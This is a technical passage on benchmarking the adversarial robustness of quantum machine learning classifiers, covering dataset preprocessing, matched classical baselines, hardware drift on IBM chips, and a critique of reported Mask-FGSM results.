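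Simulating ten qubits once is easy, but a benchmark has to do it many thousands of times. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) compared quantum and classical classifiers without adversarial attacks and reached only 18 qubits, even with a supercomputer. One of its kernel models had 108 combinations of settings, each trained five times, so every dataset took 540 training runs of hundreds of circuits each. Another needed about 30,000 circuits to compare every pair among 250 training inputs, and the 60,000 MNIST training images would make 1.8 billion pairs.

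Attacks add to the computation, since 20-step PGD computes 20 gradients for every test image at every budget and restart. PennyLane's *Conventional Datasets for QML* warns that many standard datasets are too large for current quantum models and suggests early datasets, such as the Iris flower measurements of 1936.

### One handwritten digit, several tasks

The original MNIST task is to classify a handwritten digit as one of ten, but many quantum studies keep only two digits. Bowles and colleagues sampled 15 quantum papers that used MNIST and found that only four kept all ten. The choice of digits affects the difficulty of the task. A linear classifier separates 0 from 1 almost perfectly, while 3 and 5 are among the hardest of the 45 possible pairs to tell apart.

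More than half of the 15 also reduced the resolution of the images before encoding them. Going from 28 × 28 to 4 × 4 pixels replaces each block of 49 pixels with one value, which erases thin strokes and makes many images identical. Bowles and colleagues cite Johannes Bausch's finding that 70% of the reduced test images also occur in the training set. A high score on these images may therefore be mostly memorization.

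Downscaling affects attacks unevenly. If each new pixel is the average of a block of 49 original pixels, turning one of them from black (0) to white (1) moves the average by only about 0.02, so an attack on a few pixels has little effect. But raising all 49 pixels by 0.1 moves the average by 0.1.

Principal component analysis keeps only a few weighted sums of the pixels. With two components, the 3s and 5s overlap too much for any classifier to separate them well. Pixel changes that don't alter the retained components have no effect on the circuit, so they are useless to an attacker. Other changes can have a large effect. If a component's weights form a vector of length one, changing every pixel by 0.1 can move that component by up to 2.8. A budget of 0.1 on the pixels therefore allows a much stronger attack than a budget of 0.1 on the components.

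The values must then fit the encoding. For angle encoding, Bowles and colleagues scaled features to between −π/2 and π/2 where a model's original paper gave no rule, while Ajmal and colleagues used 0 to π. For amplitude encoding on ten qubits, 784 pixels must be padded to fill 1,024 amplitudes. *Experimental evidence of generalization in quantum machine learning in small-data regime* (2026) uses zeros for breast ultrasound images of the same size, while Bowles and colleagues use a small constant. Zero padding still maps a dim and a bright copy of the same digit to the same state, but constant padding preserves some information about brightness because the constant is larger relative to a dim image.

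Kiwit and colleagues avoid the loss by adding one qubit whose rotation angle stores the brightness of each pixel. In that encoding, raising every pixel by 0.1 produces an infidelity of 0.024 for any image, so uniform brightening becomes an attack that can affect the circuit's output.

The table shows how far tasks on "handwritten digits" can differ.

| Study | Digits | What the circuit receives | Qubits |
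|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | All ten | All 784 pixels, as amplitudes | 10 |
| Nowmi and colleagues | All ten | 9 principal components as angles, or 512 features as amplitudes | 9 |
| Bowles and colleagues, neural-network models | 3 and 5 | 2 to 20 principal components | Depends on the model |
| *Experimental evidence of generalization in quantum machine learning in small-data regime* | 0 and 1 | 64 pixels of an 8 × 8 image, as amplitudes | 6 |

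The last row isn't MNIST at all. Its 360 images come from a smaller collection of digits that ships with the scikit-learn software.

On the original task of classifying all ten digits, simple classical networks reach 98.6% accuracy and convolutional ones 99.4%. These well-known baselines no longer apply once a study removes classes or pixels. The 15 sampled papers reported accuracies from 70% to 99.6%, but these figures can't be used to rank their models.

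### What a shared dataset has to fix

Two groups can say they used the same dataset only if their models received the same numbers. That takes more than a download link:

- **Source and classes.** The file version, the classes kept and any rows removed.
- **Split.** The row indices for training, validation and test data. As the power-grid study showed, a random split can leak near-copies into the test set.
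- **Preprocessing.** The code and the values it computed from the training data, including the means and weights of the principal components. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so two programs that both reduce images "to eight components" can give mirrored features.
- **Scaling.** The range, any clipping, the padding, and the order in which features go to qubits.
- **Point of attack.** Whether the attacker changes the original pixels or the reduced features, and which values count as valid there.

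Without these records, even studies that use the same public suite can differ in protocol. *A Multiclass Quantum Aligned Centroid Kernel* (2026) reuses 133 of the 160 datasets from Bowles and colleagues and mostly follows their protocol, but to save time on MNIST it tunes on random subsets of 500 training and 250 test images for each cross-validation fold. It also describes the original classical baseline as a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which is not in the search grid that Bowles and colleagues published. These differences may not matter much, but anyone comparing the two sets of rankings has to find them before judging their effect.

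A stored set of attacked inputs would also help. At four bytes per pixel, all 10,000 MNIST test images take about 31 MB for each attack and budget. The set should contain images at their original size so that models with different encodings can use it. It should also include the name and clean accuracy of the surrogate model used for each attack. If two laboratories ran the same trained model on the same files and got different scores, they would know to look for a difference in preprocessing or execution.

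Stored adversarial inputs test only transferred attacks, and developers could tune their models to resist those specific inputs. Each model therefore still needs testing with attacks built against it.

PennyLane's *Quantum Data*, the main public catalogue, lists molecules, spin systems, image circuits and several benchmark collections, but nothing described as attacked inputs. Its most relevant entry, *QML Benchmarks*, has 12 datasets, including downscaled MNIST and several of the artificial tasks from Bowles and colleagues. All 12 are ordinary classification or generation data. The larger quantum-classical comparisons of 2026, discussed below, also measure performance without attacks. Islam and Shihavuddin's power-grid study comes closest to a benchmark with attacks. It runs several attacks on four datasets, but much of the work uses weak detectors.

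### Larger images, malware and sensor data

Kiwit and colleagues released compact circuits for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the CIFAR-10 photographs and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. The circuits use the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so their depth grows only linearly with the number of qubits. Quantum classifiers did well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but struggled on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Making the circuit depend nonlinearly on the input added several percentage points but did not make the models competitive with the best classical methods. A robustness test on CIFAR-10 would therefore start from weak quantum models, for which retention is easy to misread.

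*Quantum Transfer Learning with Adversarial Robustness for Classification of High-Resolution Image Datasets* (2024) handles larger images by combining a quantum circuit with a classical network pretrained on other images. The attack passes through the classical network before it reaches the circuit, so the result depends heavily on the classical part. A test with the circuit removed would show how much of the result is due to the classical network.

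Precompiled circuits only approximate the images they encode, which can affect classification results. *MNISQ* (Placidi, Hataya and colleagues, 2023) provides 4.95 million ten-qubit circuits made from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of Japanese characters, at minimum fidelities of 80%, 90% and 95%. Its quantum-kernel classifier scored 94.9%, 97.3% and 97.9% on the MNIST circuits at these three levels. On Fashion-MNIST, its score rose from 82.0% to 86.8%.

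Their fidelity is the overlap of two states, not its square. A 95% minimum therefore allows an encoding error of up to 0.10 in the infidelity used earlier, and an 80% minimum allows 0.36. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.1 radians under eight-qubit angle encoding moves the state by only 0.020, so the encoding error could be larger than the effect of the attack. Each altered image also needs a newly compiled circuit, which has its own error, so a study should compile an unaltered image twice with slightly different settings and measure how much the state moves. PennyLane's *MNISQ* has only some of the MNIST training circuits, at the 90% level, so the name "MNISQ" does not specify a dataset either.

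Malware and sensor data come from settings with realistic attackers. Razavi-Far and colleagues give the ClaMP malware collection as an example, and Nowmi and colleagues used Android malware. Deciding which changes are valid is difficult because an altered malware file has to keep working and altered sensor readings have to be physically consistent. Running PGD on a table of features guarantees neither. These datasets can test whether a plausible attack would succeed only if the study includes such constraints.

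Artificial data give the researcher control instead. *How Much Reconstruction Does Quantum Machine Learning Need?* (2026) splits the features into two halves, reduces them to one number each, u and v, and labels an input by the sign of

(1 − α)(u + v) + 2αuv.

Each half contributes separately to the label at α = 0, but at α = 1 the label depends only on the product uv, so a model that sees one half can do no better than chance. Raising α while holding the budget fixed would show whether robustness drops when a model has to combine distant features. The four symbols that Wendlinger and colleagues drew give similar control over images.

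### Data that start as quantum states

Quantum data need no encoding step. A common task is to classify the ground states, or lowest-energy states, of a chain of interacting spins by their phase of matter. Researchers have studied attacks using the Ising chain and the related cluster-Ising chain, and Zhang and colleagues classified cluster states in a 20-qubit hardware experiment.

*Entangled Datasets for Quantum Machine Learning* (Schatzki, Arrasmith and colleagues, 2021) introduced NTangled, a dataset of quantum states with set amounts of entanglement. Entanglement is a correlation between qubits that describing each qubit separately cannot capture. The dataset stores each state compactly as a circuit with its trained angles. The task is to distinguish highly entangled states from weakly entangled ones.

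NTangled's entanglement labels are useful for robustness research because anyone can calculate whether an altered state still belongs to its class, whereas people have to judge whether an altered image of a 3 is still a 3. Schatzki and colleagues do not discuss this advantage, but they prove that their entanglement measure changes by at most 2√2 times the trace distance between two states. If the classes have values of 0.05 and 0.35, a change with a trace distance below 0.106, or an infidelity below 0.011, cannot turn a state from one class into a state from the other, so a model that changes its predicted label in response is wrong.

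*How Much Reconstruction Does Quantum Machine Learning Need?* includes a two-qubit classification task with an adjustable angle θ. One class is cos θ|00⟩ + sin θ|11⟩ and the other is cos θ|01⟩ + sin θ|10⟩, with a little noise. At θ = 0, measuring the second qubit reveals the class. At θ = π/4, each qubit gives 0 and 1 equally often in both classes, so the class can be identified only by comparing the two results. Flipping the second qubit turns one class exactly into the other, so a model that changes its label after that flip is correct.

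Perrier, Youssry and Ferrie (2021) provide 52 datasets of 10,000 samples each in *QDataset*, from simulations of one and two qubits with and without noise. They designed the collection mainly for classical algorithms that control quantum devices, reconstruct quantum states or characterize noise. Researchers could use it to test whether small changes to measurement records fool a noise detector, but the simulated systems are too small to test how a quantum classifier's robustness changes with the number of qubits.

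*Quantum Circuit Vision* (2026) reports that NTangled, QDataSet and MNISQ all lack machine-readable citations and structured documentation of how the data were made and what they are for.

### Is classical data a fair test?

Schatzki and colleagues argue for benchmarking quantum models on quantum data. A benchmark on classical data tests the encoding and the trainable circuit together, so a bad encoding can make a good circuit perform poorly. They also doubt that quantum models can gain any advantage on classical data. Theory gives some reason to expect an advantage on data from quantum processes that classical computers cannot reproduce efficiently.

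Placidi and colleagues point out that quantum states from a physical experiment are difficult to move into a quantum computer. Classical models also cannot read these states directly, so a benchmark built on them has no obvious baseline. They also note that artificial problems with a proven quantum advantage may not resemble anything people want to solve.

Quantum datasets can also be too easy. *Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks are Effectively Classically Simulable* (Bermejo, Braccia and colleagues, 2024) examined quantum convolutional networks, which process neighbouring qubits together and discard some qubits after each layer. At random starting angles, these networks respond mostly to measurements of a few qubits at a time, and such measurements were enough to solve the usual benchmark datasets, including the quantum ones. A classical substitute trained on these measurements matched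 or beat the quantum networks on every benchmark, with up to 1,024 qubits. With quantum data, a quantum device still has to measure the states once, but it does not have to run the network.

Bermejo and colleagues do not rule out harder datasets where the quantum network would be necessary, and they say the field badly needs some. Their result also has a security implication that they did not test. An attacker could use a classical substitute for a quantum classifier as a surrogate that takes little compute to run, and compute exact gradients on it.

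Robustness studies should choose their data to match the attacker. Someone who tampers with network traffic or images attacks through the encoding, so the test should include it. This makes the objection about mixing the effects of the encoding and the circuit much weaker, though it still applies to any claim that the circuit itself is robust. Quantum data suit guarantees about perturbed states, and attackers who can interfere with a quantum sensor or a link between quantum devices. A good result on classical data is little evidence of robustness on quantum data, and vice versa.

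### What happened when quantum models faced standard baselines

Bowles and colleagues examined 55 quantum machine learning papers with the word "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% claimed that a quantum model had beaten a classical one, and only three reported the reverse. Searching for "outperform" biases the sample towards claims of success, although other search terms gave similar patterns.

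Selection can make quantum models look better than classical ones even when they are worse on average and no one cheats. In one simulation, 100 researchers each try 20 quantum models, whose true average accuracy is 0.55, and publish the best. Each compares it with a single classical model from a group with an average accuracy of 0.65. The published quantum models average 0.74. A robustness study would have the same problem if it tried 20 circuits and reported the one that best resists PGD next to one ordinary classical network.

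To avoid hand-picking papers, Bowles and colleagues started with 3,500, kept the 561 with at least 30 citations, and narrowed these to 29 that proposed a suitable classifier. They drew 15 at random and could implement 11, which gave them 12 quantum models. The models covered variational circuits, quantum kernels and quantum convolutional networks. The 160 datasets came from six two-class tasks, of which five were artificial and one was to distinguish MNIST 3s from 5s.

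The classical baselines were a small neural network, a support vector machine and a convolutional network. Bowles and colleagues tuned all models, classical and quantum, by grid search with five-fold cross-validation. The grid had 27 combinations of settings for the neural network, 16 for the support vector machine and between 3 and 108 for the quantum models. They call the baselines "out-of-the-box" in the sense that these are standard models, well short of the best that classical machine learning can offer, though some readers have taken the term to mean untuned.

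In each of the three families, the classical model ranked first overall. The neural network came first in four of the seven benchmarks for its family. A hybrid that places a quantum circuit between two classical layers came first in the other three, and it did just as well on MNIST with its entangling gates removed. Two other quantum models lost accuracy without entanglement, but it is unclear whether this was due to the loss of entanglement itself or to the circuits becoming less flexible.

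The two variational models with amplitude encoding came last in five of the seven benchmarks. This matters for the attack studies because amplitude-encoded models were the ones that resisted transferred classical attacks. The two models' poor results may be partly due to input scaling, which the main search did not vary. Shrinking the inputs sometimes helped them.

The benchmark measured only accuracy, so it is not evidence that classical models are more robust. Its circuits were also small, and its citation threshold favoured older designs. However, it shows that a quantum model's lead over classical models can disappear when someone other than its developers chooses and tunes the baseline.

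Later comparisons mostly agree. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning*, tested seven pairs of models and found that the quantum models did not yet surpass the classical ones in overall prediction, stability or training time, though they saw promise in filtering noise and limiting false positives. *Benchmarking Quantum Kernel Support Vector Machines Against Classical Baselines on Tabular Data* (2026) ran 970 experiments on eight datasets. On six datasets, the quantum kernels improved faster than the classical models as the training set grew, but still trailed them when trained on all the available data.

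Gince, Sarkar and Kourtis (2026), in *A fermionic framework for quantum machine learning benchmarks*, built a baseline that more closely matches the quantum model being tested. They restrict the model to gates that describe non-interacting particles (free fermions) and keep the preprocessing, encoding, measurement and tuning budget as close to the original as possible. The restricted circuit still produces superposition and entanglement, but an ordinary computer can track it with a 2n by 2n matrix, where n is the number of qubits. For 20 qubits, that is 1,600 entries instead of about a million amplitudes.

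The restricted version of a general trainable circuit tied with the original on 28 of 31 dataset configurations. The restricted version of a second model, which uses random circuits to generate features, beat its original. For a third model, a quantum kernel known as IQP, the restricted version did clearly worse than all three unrestricted models. Gince and colleagues conclude that a performance gain counts as quantum only if the model beats closely matched restricted versions. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the IQP kernel met it and an ordinary support vector machine might still match the kernel's performance.

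A restricted version would be a useful addition to an attack study because the attacker could use the same budget on nearly the same encoding. Gince and colleagues have released software that builds restricted versions automatically, exactly for some circuits and approximately for others.

### What to match, and what it costs

A "matched" baseline can be matched in several respects, and no single baseline can satisfy all of them.

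| Held equal | What the comparison can show | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Which complete system is more robust | Input size, computing time, clean accuracy |
| Number of input features | Which model copes better with the same reduced input | The classical model gives up information it could have used |
| Number of parameters | Whether size alone explains the difference | What each parameter does |
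| Tuning budget | Whether one side won by searching harder | Hours of computing, if the budget counts trials; trials, if it counts hours |
| Clean accuracy | Which model loses less from the same start | Quality of training, if one model had to be held back |
| Circuit design | Whether entanglement or hard-to-simulate gates matter | Distance from the best classical model |

These matching criteria conflict for Ajmal and colleagues' intrusion detector, which has 24 trainable angles. A baseline given the same original data would use all 78 features, while one given the same inputs as the circuit would use only four. A network with four inputs, four hidden units and one output has 25 parameters, close to the circuit's 24. But if that network reached 97% clean accuracy after tuning, matching the circuit's accuracy of at most 92% would require stopping its training early, so it would no longer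 be properly tuned.

Giving both models the same data also means giving it in a form each can use. Placidi and colleagues saw likely quantum advantage in the gap between their quantum kernel, which reached 97.9% on MNIST, and a classical sequence model, which reached 77.8%. But the sequence model read the circuits as program text and had to recover the digit from a list of gates, while an ordinary network that sees the pixels gets 98.6%. The quantum kernel is also not hard to compute classically. Without encoding error, amplitude encoding of images scaled to length one gives K = (x · x′)², a polynomial kernel that a classical support vector machine can use directly. In *Quantum Deep Learning*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) note more generally that apparent quantum advantages can disappear once classical models get comparable access to the data.

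Parameter counts are a popular but poor way to match models. Bowles and colleagues reject them because parameters play different roles in different models, and nobody demands equal counts when comparing a kernel method with a neural network. The count can still serve as one control among several. *Do Quantum Transformers Help?* (2026) sizes a classical network to about 200 to 220 parameters, the median for its quantum models, so a quantum win over that network would rule out parameter count as the explanation. It also adds several standard classical methods but leaves the strongest, boosted decision trees, at their default settings. A quantum win over these trees would be weaker evidence than a win over tuned ones. According to *Quantum Circuit-Based Learning Models*, other studies look for a quantum benefit in training epochs, gate counts or inference time, so models could be matched on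 those measures too.

An equal tuning budget is hard to define because it can mean equal trials or equal computing time. Twenty trials each may take a week of simulation for the quantum model and a minute for the classical one, while equal time would give the classical model thousands of trials. Choosing settings by clean accuracy ignores how far the outputs lie from the decision boundary, a distance that differed greatly between Ajmal and colleagues' two detectors. If researchers choose one model's settings by accuracy under attack, they have to do the same for the other, using validation data that the final test does not reuse.

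Scores under attack depend strongly on clean accuracy, so robustness studies have good reason to compare models that match on it. Wendlinger and colleagues achieved a close match, but they used a very simple task to do so. Deliberately weakening the stronger model is worse, since nobody would deploy it that way. A third option is to attack only the inputs that both models label correctly. On the Android malware data, where Nowmi and colleagues reported clean accuracies of 95.9% and 49.8%, that would leave between 46% and 50% of the test set, probably the easier inputs.

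Using several baselines is more practical than looking for a perfect one. A well-tuned classical model on the full original data shows what a user would give up by choosing the quantum model. A second classical model on the same reduced features as the quantum model separates the effect of the model from that of the preprocessing. A version of the circuit without entanglement, or with free-fermion gates, tests whether the quantum part contributes anything. Studies should test each baseline with attacks built against it, using one perturbation budget set on the original inputs where the preprocessing allows it. Plotting accuracy against that budget, starting at zero, shows each model's clean accuracy and how much it loses under attack, without forcing the models to match on clean accuracy.

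## Reporting the state of the quantum hardware

Anyone can repeat a comparison in exact simulation if the test set is fixed and the baselines are tuned. On a quantum processor, however, the same trained circuit and input can give a different ⟨Z⟩ the next day, or a few minutes later on other qubits of the same chip. A robustness result from hardware therefore needs a record of the chip's condition during the experiment.

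### What can change between two runs

When a compiler rewrites a circuit for a chip, it also selects the physical qubits, which affects the result because qubits on one chip vary in quality. The result also depends on the number of two-qubit gates in the rewritten circuit, since these gates cause more errors than single-qubit ones. Longer running times add errors because a qubit in |1⟩ decays to |0⟩ over a typical time T₁, and a qubit in superposition loses the phase relation between its two amplitudes over a typical time T₂. On a cloud service, the operator can recalibrate the chip while a job waits in the queue, so the compiler may have selected qubits using error rates that no longer hold when the circuit runs.

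Most of these errors push ⟨Z⟩ towards zero. Readout errors can also shift it to one side. If the device reads a 0 correctly with probability f₀ and a 1 with probability f₁, the measured average is

(f₀ − f₁) + (f₀ + f₁ − 1)⟨Z⟩.

On the 20 qubits that Zhang and colleagues used, f₀ averaged 0.958 and f₁ averaged 0.893. With these values, a true ⟨Z⟩ of −0.05 is measured as +0.02, so the input gets the wrong label even without an attack. The same happens to every input with a true ⟨Z⟩ between −0.076 and 0. If Zhang and colleagues had not corrected for readout errors, one class would have looked easier to attack than the other.

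Error mitigation that adjusts the reported average after measurement can change a robustness score without changing the model. A study should give its results with and without this mitigation.

### Early work on reproducibility

Dasgupta and Humble (2022), in *Assessing the Stability of Noisy Quantum Computation*, distinguished four properties that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how close an output is to the correct one, and reproducibility is how close it is to the output of an earlier run. A device is reliable if its error rates stay steady, and a program is stable if its output stays within set limits while the noise changes. A chip with constant noise can therefore give stable results that are wrong. To illustrate poor reproducibility, they ran the same four-qubit program on an IBM processor on 17 June and 31 July 2022 and got different distributions of outcomes.

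In *Characterizing the Reproducibility of Noisy Quantum Circuits*, Dasgupta and Humble (2022) had already asked whether calibration data can predict such differences. In April 2021, they ran a one-gate circuit on each of the 27 qubits of another IBM processor, with 203 repetitions of 8,192 shots in a half-hour reservation. They combined each qubit's gate error and two readout errors into a limit on how far the output can stray from the ideal. The limit held for the qubits they tested. But they worked out the gate error from the outputs of the same circuits, so the result is weak evidence that calibration data can predict a new run.

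An earlier version of their model left out the gate error and failed on 5 of the 27 qubits, even though the circuit had only one gate. Reported error rates are useful for prediction only if the noise model built on them includes the errors that substantially affect the results.

### Repeat runs on two IBM processors

The most detailed recent evidence on drift comes from a physics simulation. In *Instanton tunnelling as a verifiable benchmark for digital quantum simulation*, Hellstern and Maussner (2026) used eight qubits to simulate a particle tunnelling between two wells. The tunnelling rate gives an energy difference that a classical computer can calculate exactly, so they could measure the error of every run. Each run had 28 circuits of 4,096 shots each, and the largest circuit had 354 two-qubit gates.

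They ran this protocol nine times on IBM's Kingston processor and five times on Fez, the chip that Ajmal and colleagues used for their intrusion detector. Runs a few minutes apart agreed within sampling error, but the averages of two sessions nearly three weeks apart differed by 6.1%. The energy varied by 2.7% between single runs, nearly seven times the error bar expected from the shots alone.

In September, IBM's published calibration summary listed the same median error rates for all four runs on one day, yet the first run differed by 3.2% from the average of the three runs about ten hours later. The compiler had also put the first run on different qubits from the later ones, although the random seed was the same. The seed fixes only the compiler's random choices. The compiler also uses each qubit's calibration data, which had probably changed even though the medians had not.

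To separate the effect of drift from that of qubit choice, they repeated the protocol on Kingston in November 2026 and used the same qubits in four of the five runs.

| Start of run (UTC) | Qubits | Deviation from the exact energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November, 10:24 | Fixed | +8.7% |
| 2 November, 10:26 | Fixed | +8.9% |
| 4 November, 13:53 | Fixed | +6.4% |
| 4 November, 14:57 | Fixed | +4.0% |
| 4 November, 15:00 | Chosen by the compiler | +1.0% |

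On the same qubits, the result changed by 2.4 percentage points in 64 minutes, about four times the expected sampling error of the difference. Three minutes later, switching to a different set of qubits changed it by another 3.0 points. Each estimate comes from only one pair of runs, so the sizes are rough. In September, three runs spread over 104 minutes had agreed. Runs an hour apart are therefore not always comparable.

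Fixing the qubits did not guarantee a better result. The fixed chain had given an error of only 0.7% in September, but by November one of its connections had become two to three times worse than the chip's median. Using the same qubits makes runs comparable, but choosing them again may make the runs more accurate.

An adversarial test compares clean inputs with attacked ones, so these effects can be mistaken for an attack or hide one. If all the clean circuits run in the morning and all the attacked ones in the afternoon, the measured robustness will include drift. The compiler can cause the same problem within one job by placing circuits on different qubits. In Hellstern and Maussner's first run, it spread the 28 circuits over three chains of qubits. The analysis compares 14 pairs of circuits, and in 5 of them the two circuits ran on different chains, although in 4 of those 5 the second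 chain was only the first in reverse order.

Comparisons between devices also need several sessions. The tunnelling signal had an average strength of 0.85 on the Kingston chip and 0.77 on the Fez chip, where 1 means no loss. If every run is counted as independent, this difference is 5.5 standard errors. Hellstern and Maussner instead compared session averages, using four sessions on one chip and three on the other, and found weaker evidence of a difference (p-value about 0.02). For the energy itself, the p-value was about 0.10, so they do not claim a difference.

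If a classifier's output shrank by the same two factors, an input with a noiseless ⟨Z⟩ of 0.6 would have a certified infidelity of 0.070 on Kingston and 0.057 on Fez, compared with 0.100 in exact simulation. Error mitigation could also change this figure. Hellstern and Maussner tried zero-noise extrapolation, which runs a circuit at several increased noise levels and extrapolates the results back to zero noise. It restored the signal strength to 1.01, but it did not make the energy more accurate, and some estimated probabilities were negative.

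### What providers disclose

Researchers can record only the conditions that they control or that the provider makes available. *Toward Standardized Quantum Provenance* (Peltonen, Stirbu and colleagues, 2026) compares the public documentation of 15 quantum platforms, 12 of them run by hardware makers and three by cloud services that resell access. Provenance is the full history of a result, from the submitted program to the processed output. Coverage was fragmented for all types of provenance data and weakest for compilation. The compilation gap is serious for robustness studies because, as the IBM runs show, compilation determines which qubits run the circuit.

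They did not submit any jobs for the comparison, so a field that a provider documents may still be empty in practice.

Peltonen and colleagues propose a common record that combines information from the provider with information from the user's own software. It covers the submitted and compiled programs, the compiler settings, the device and its measured properties, the execution history, any processing of the results, and the software environment. It also gives the source of each value and, where relevant, the time to which the value applies.

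Two of their rules are especially useful for robustness studies. First, a record must not present a device's current properties as those of an earlier run. Someone who downloads calibration data while writing the paper, months after the experiment, breaks this rule. Second, a record must explain any blank field. The provider may not expose the value, the user may have failed to save it, it may not apply to that type of hardware, or it may no longer be available. Readers can more easily forgive a value that the provider does not expose or that does not apply than one the user failed to save.

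The proposal uses adapters, small programs that translate each provider's data into the common format, so providers don't have to agree on anything first. A prototype produced valid records for three example jobs, one each through Amazon Braket, IBM and IonQ, and accounted for 21 items in each. The examples used stored, cleaned data rather than live jobs. The prototype shows that one format can hold records from different providers, but not that researchers can collect complete records in daily use.

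### Two experiments with attacks on superconducting chips

Researchers who run their own chips have direct access to this information. In *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) reported the first experimental demonstration of adversarial attacks on quantum classifiers. They trained a ten-qubit classifier to distinguish hand from breast MRI scans of 16 × 16 pixels, and it reached 97% accuracy on the test images. They then computed attacks on a classical computer and ran 50 of the resulting images on the chip, which misclassified all of them.

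Their second task was to recognize whether a chain of qubits was in a thermal state, where an initial pattern has faded, or a localized one, where it persists. Here they optimized the attack on the chip, and the attack added three small rotations to each qubit during state preparation. Of the 20 states they show, the classifier mislabelled all ten localized ones and half of the thermal ones. They also measured each qubit before and after the attack to check that the states still looked thermal or localized.

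Adversarial training raised accuracy on both clean and attacked scans to nearly 100%. This is encouraging, but the attacked scans used for testing came from the same method as those used in training. The published algorithm for the image attack also sets no fixed perturbation budget. How far the pixels move depends on the number of steps and the learning rate, so the attack's 100% success rate is hard to compare with other results.

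Zhang and colleagues extended this kind of experiment to 20 qubits. Both groups describe their hardware in much more detail than most users of cloud devices can, including figures for the specific qubits they used.

| | Ren and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 10 in a chain, on a 36-qubit chip | 20 in a chain, on a 72-qubit chip |
| T₁ | 131 to 173 µs | Median 19.6 µs |
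| Single-qubit gate error | About 0.08% | About 0.17% |
| Two-qubit gate error, with gates running in parallel | About 0.72% | About 1.98% |
| Error suppression or correction | Extra pulses to protect idle qubits; shortened circuits | Correction of readout errors |
| Source of the attack on images | Classical computer | Gradients measured on the chip |

The second experiment used a noisier chip, with more than twice the error per two-qubit gate and a T₁ about eight times shorter. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of shots or the dates of the runs, so readers can't calculate the sampling error or tell whether clean and attacked inputs ran close together in time.

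### Mask-FGSM on 20 qubits

For their image task, Zhang and colleagues used 600 handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset, half Q and half T. They shrank each image to 15 × 15 pixels and encoded the central 169 pixels as rotation angles. The trained circuit scored 96% on 100 test images.

On the chip, FGSM would need 338 circuits per image, two for each pixel. Mask-FGSM cuts this cost by attacking only the pixels that matter most on average:

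1. Measure the gradients of 20 test images on the chip and average their absolute values, pixel by pixel.
2. Keep the 15% of pixels with the largest averages. This set is the mask.
3. For each image to be attacked, measure the gradient only for the pixels in the mask, and move each of them by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

The mask contains about 25 of the 169 pixels, so each image needs about 50 circuits. For small changes, the effect of FGSM on the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. The selected pixels account for about 90% of that sum, so the mask loses roughly a tenth of the effect for a typical image. It also leaves out pixels with tiny gradients, whose measured signs are mostly noise. In a simulation with 12 qubits, attacking a quarter of the pixels worked about as well as attacking all of them. Because every image shares one mask, an image whose sensitive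 pixels lie outside it faces a weaker attack, and the model will look more robust on that image than it is.

The second task uses cluster states, chains of qubits in which each is entangled with its neighbours. Once the chain is prepared, its qubits are rotated by an angle α. The state is labelled "non-excited" if α is below π/2 and "excited" if it is above. The classifier labelled all 100 test states correctly. The attack changes the angles of the eight middle qubits, where the gradients were largest. This makes the correct label uncertain, because the two classes are defined by a single angle for the whole chain. A large enough change would turn one class into the other, and the classifier would then be right to change its answer.

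Adversarial training again helped against the attack used to produce the training examples. Zhang and colleagues made 200 attacked samples for each task and filled half of every training batch with them. On the letters, the retrained model scored 87% on attacked images, but its accuracy on clean ones fell to 88%. On the cluster states, it scored 100% on both attacked and clean samples. They measured the retrained model's robustness score on 200 samples per task, 100 from each class. They explain the improvement by showing that training turns the gradient away from the direction of the stored perturbations. An attacker would then compute a new gradient on the retrained model. They acknowledge this limit and describe adversarial training as a patch against known attacks.

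### What the small gap between the bounds shows

Zhang and colleagues took ten samples per task, five from each class, and strengthened the attack in steps until the label changed. At each step, they reconstructed the state of the output qubit from repeated measurements. This gave an upper bound on the robustness radius, which they compared with the certified lower bound. The average gap was 0.00296 for the letters and 0.00325 for the cluster states. They conclude that Mask-FGSM is close to the best possible attack.

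The gap doesn't support that conclusion, because both distances describe the output qubit and not the input. Besides ⟨Z⟩, a qubit has two other averages, ⟨X⟩ and ⟨Y⟩, from measurements along other axes. If r and s are the lists of all three averages before and after the attack, the fidelity of the two states is

F = ½[1 + r · s + √(1 − |r|²) √(1 − |s|²)].

An attack that reaches the decision boundary brings ⟨Z⟩ to zero. If ⟨X⟩ and ⟨Y⟩ are zero before and after the attack, the infidelity between the original and attacked states is ½[1 − √(1 − ⟨Z⟩²)], where ⟨Z⟩ is the value before the attack. This equals the certified lower bound, so the gap between the infidelity and the bound is zero however much the attack changed the pixels.

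The gap is also small in less special cases. With ⟨Z⟩ = 0.6 before the attack and ⟨X⟩ = 0.3 before and after, the infidelity is 0.101 and the lower bound is 0.100. The gap is wide only when ⟨X⟩ or ⟨Y⟩ changes a lot. If ⟨X⟩ changed from 0.3 to −0.3, the gap would be 0.09. Qubits on this chip lose their phase in a median time of 2.3 µs, which pushes ⟨X⟩ and ⟨Y⟩ towards zero and makes small gaps more likely.

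The measurements do support the narrower conclusion that the attack moved the output qubit almost straight to the decision boundary, and the reconstructed states agree well with the measured label probabilities. Showing that the attack was nearly optimal would require comparing the pixel change it needed with the smallest change that stronger attacks can find. An ordinary computer can simulate 20 qubits, so it could run one such attack, PGD with several restarts, on the same trained circuit.

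### How the 64-fold advantage arises

The quantum model's robustness score was 64 times that of a classical network with 167 parameters, in large part because of the score's formula, 1/(1 + e^S), where S is sensitivity. Before adversarial training, the quantum model scored 0.0089 on the letters, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 4.7. A score 64 times lower, about 0.00014, corresponds to a sensitivity of about 8.9. These sensitivities are only representative because the reported scores are averages over many inputs, but they show that a less than twofold difference in sensitivity can produce a 64-fold difference in score.

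The formula exaggerates differences between sensitive models because the score is close to e^−S when S is large. Lower sensitivities in the same ratio, such as 1 and 1.9, give scores of 0.27 and 0.13, a twofold difference. A report that uses this score should also include the sensitivities.

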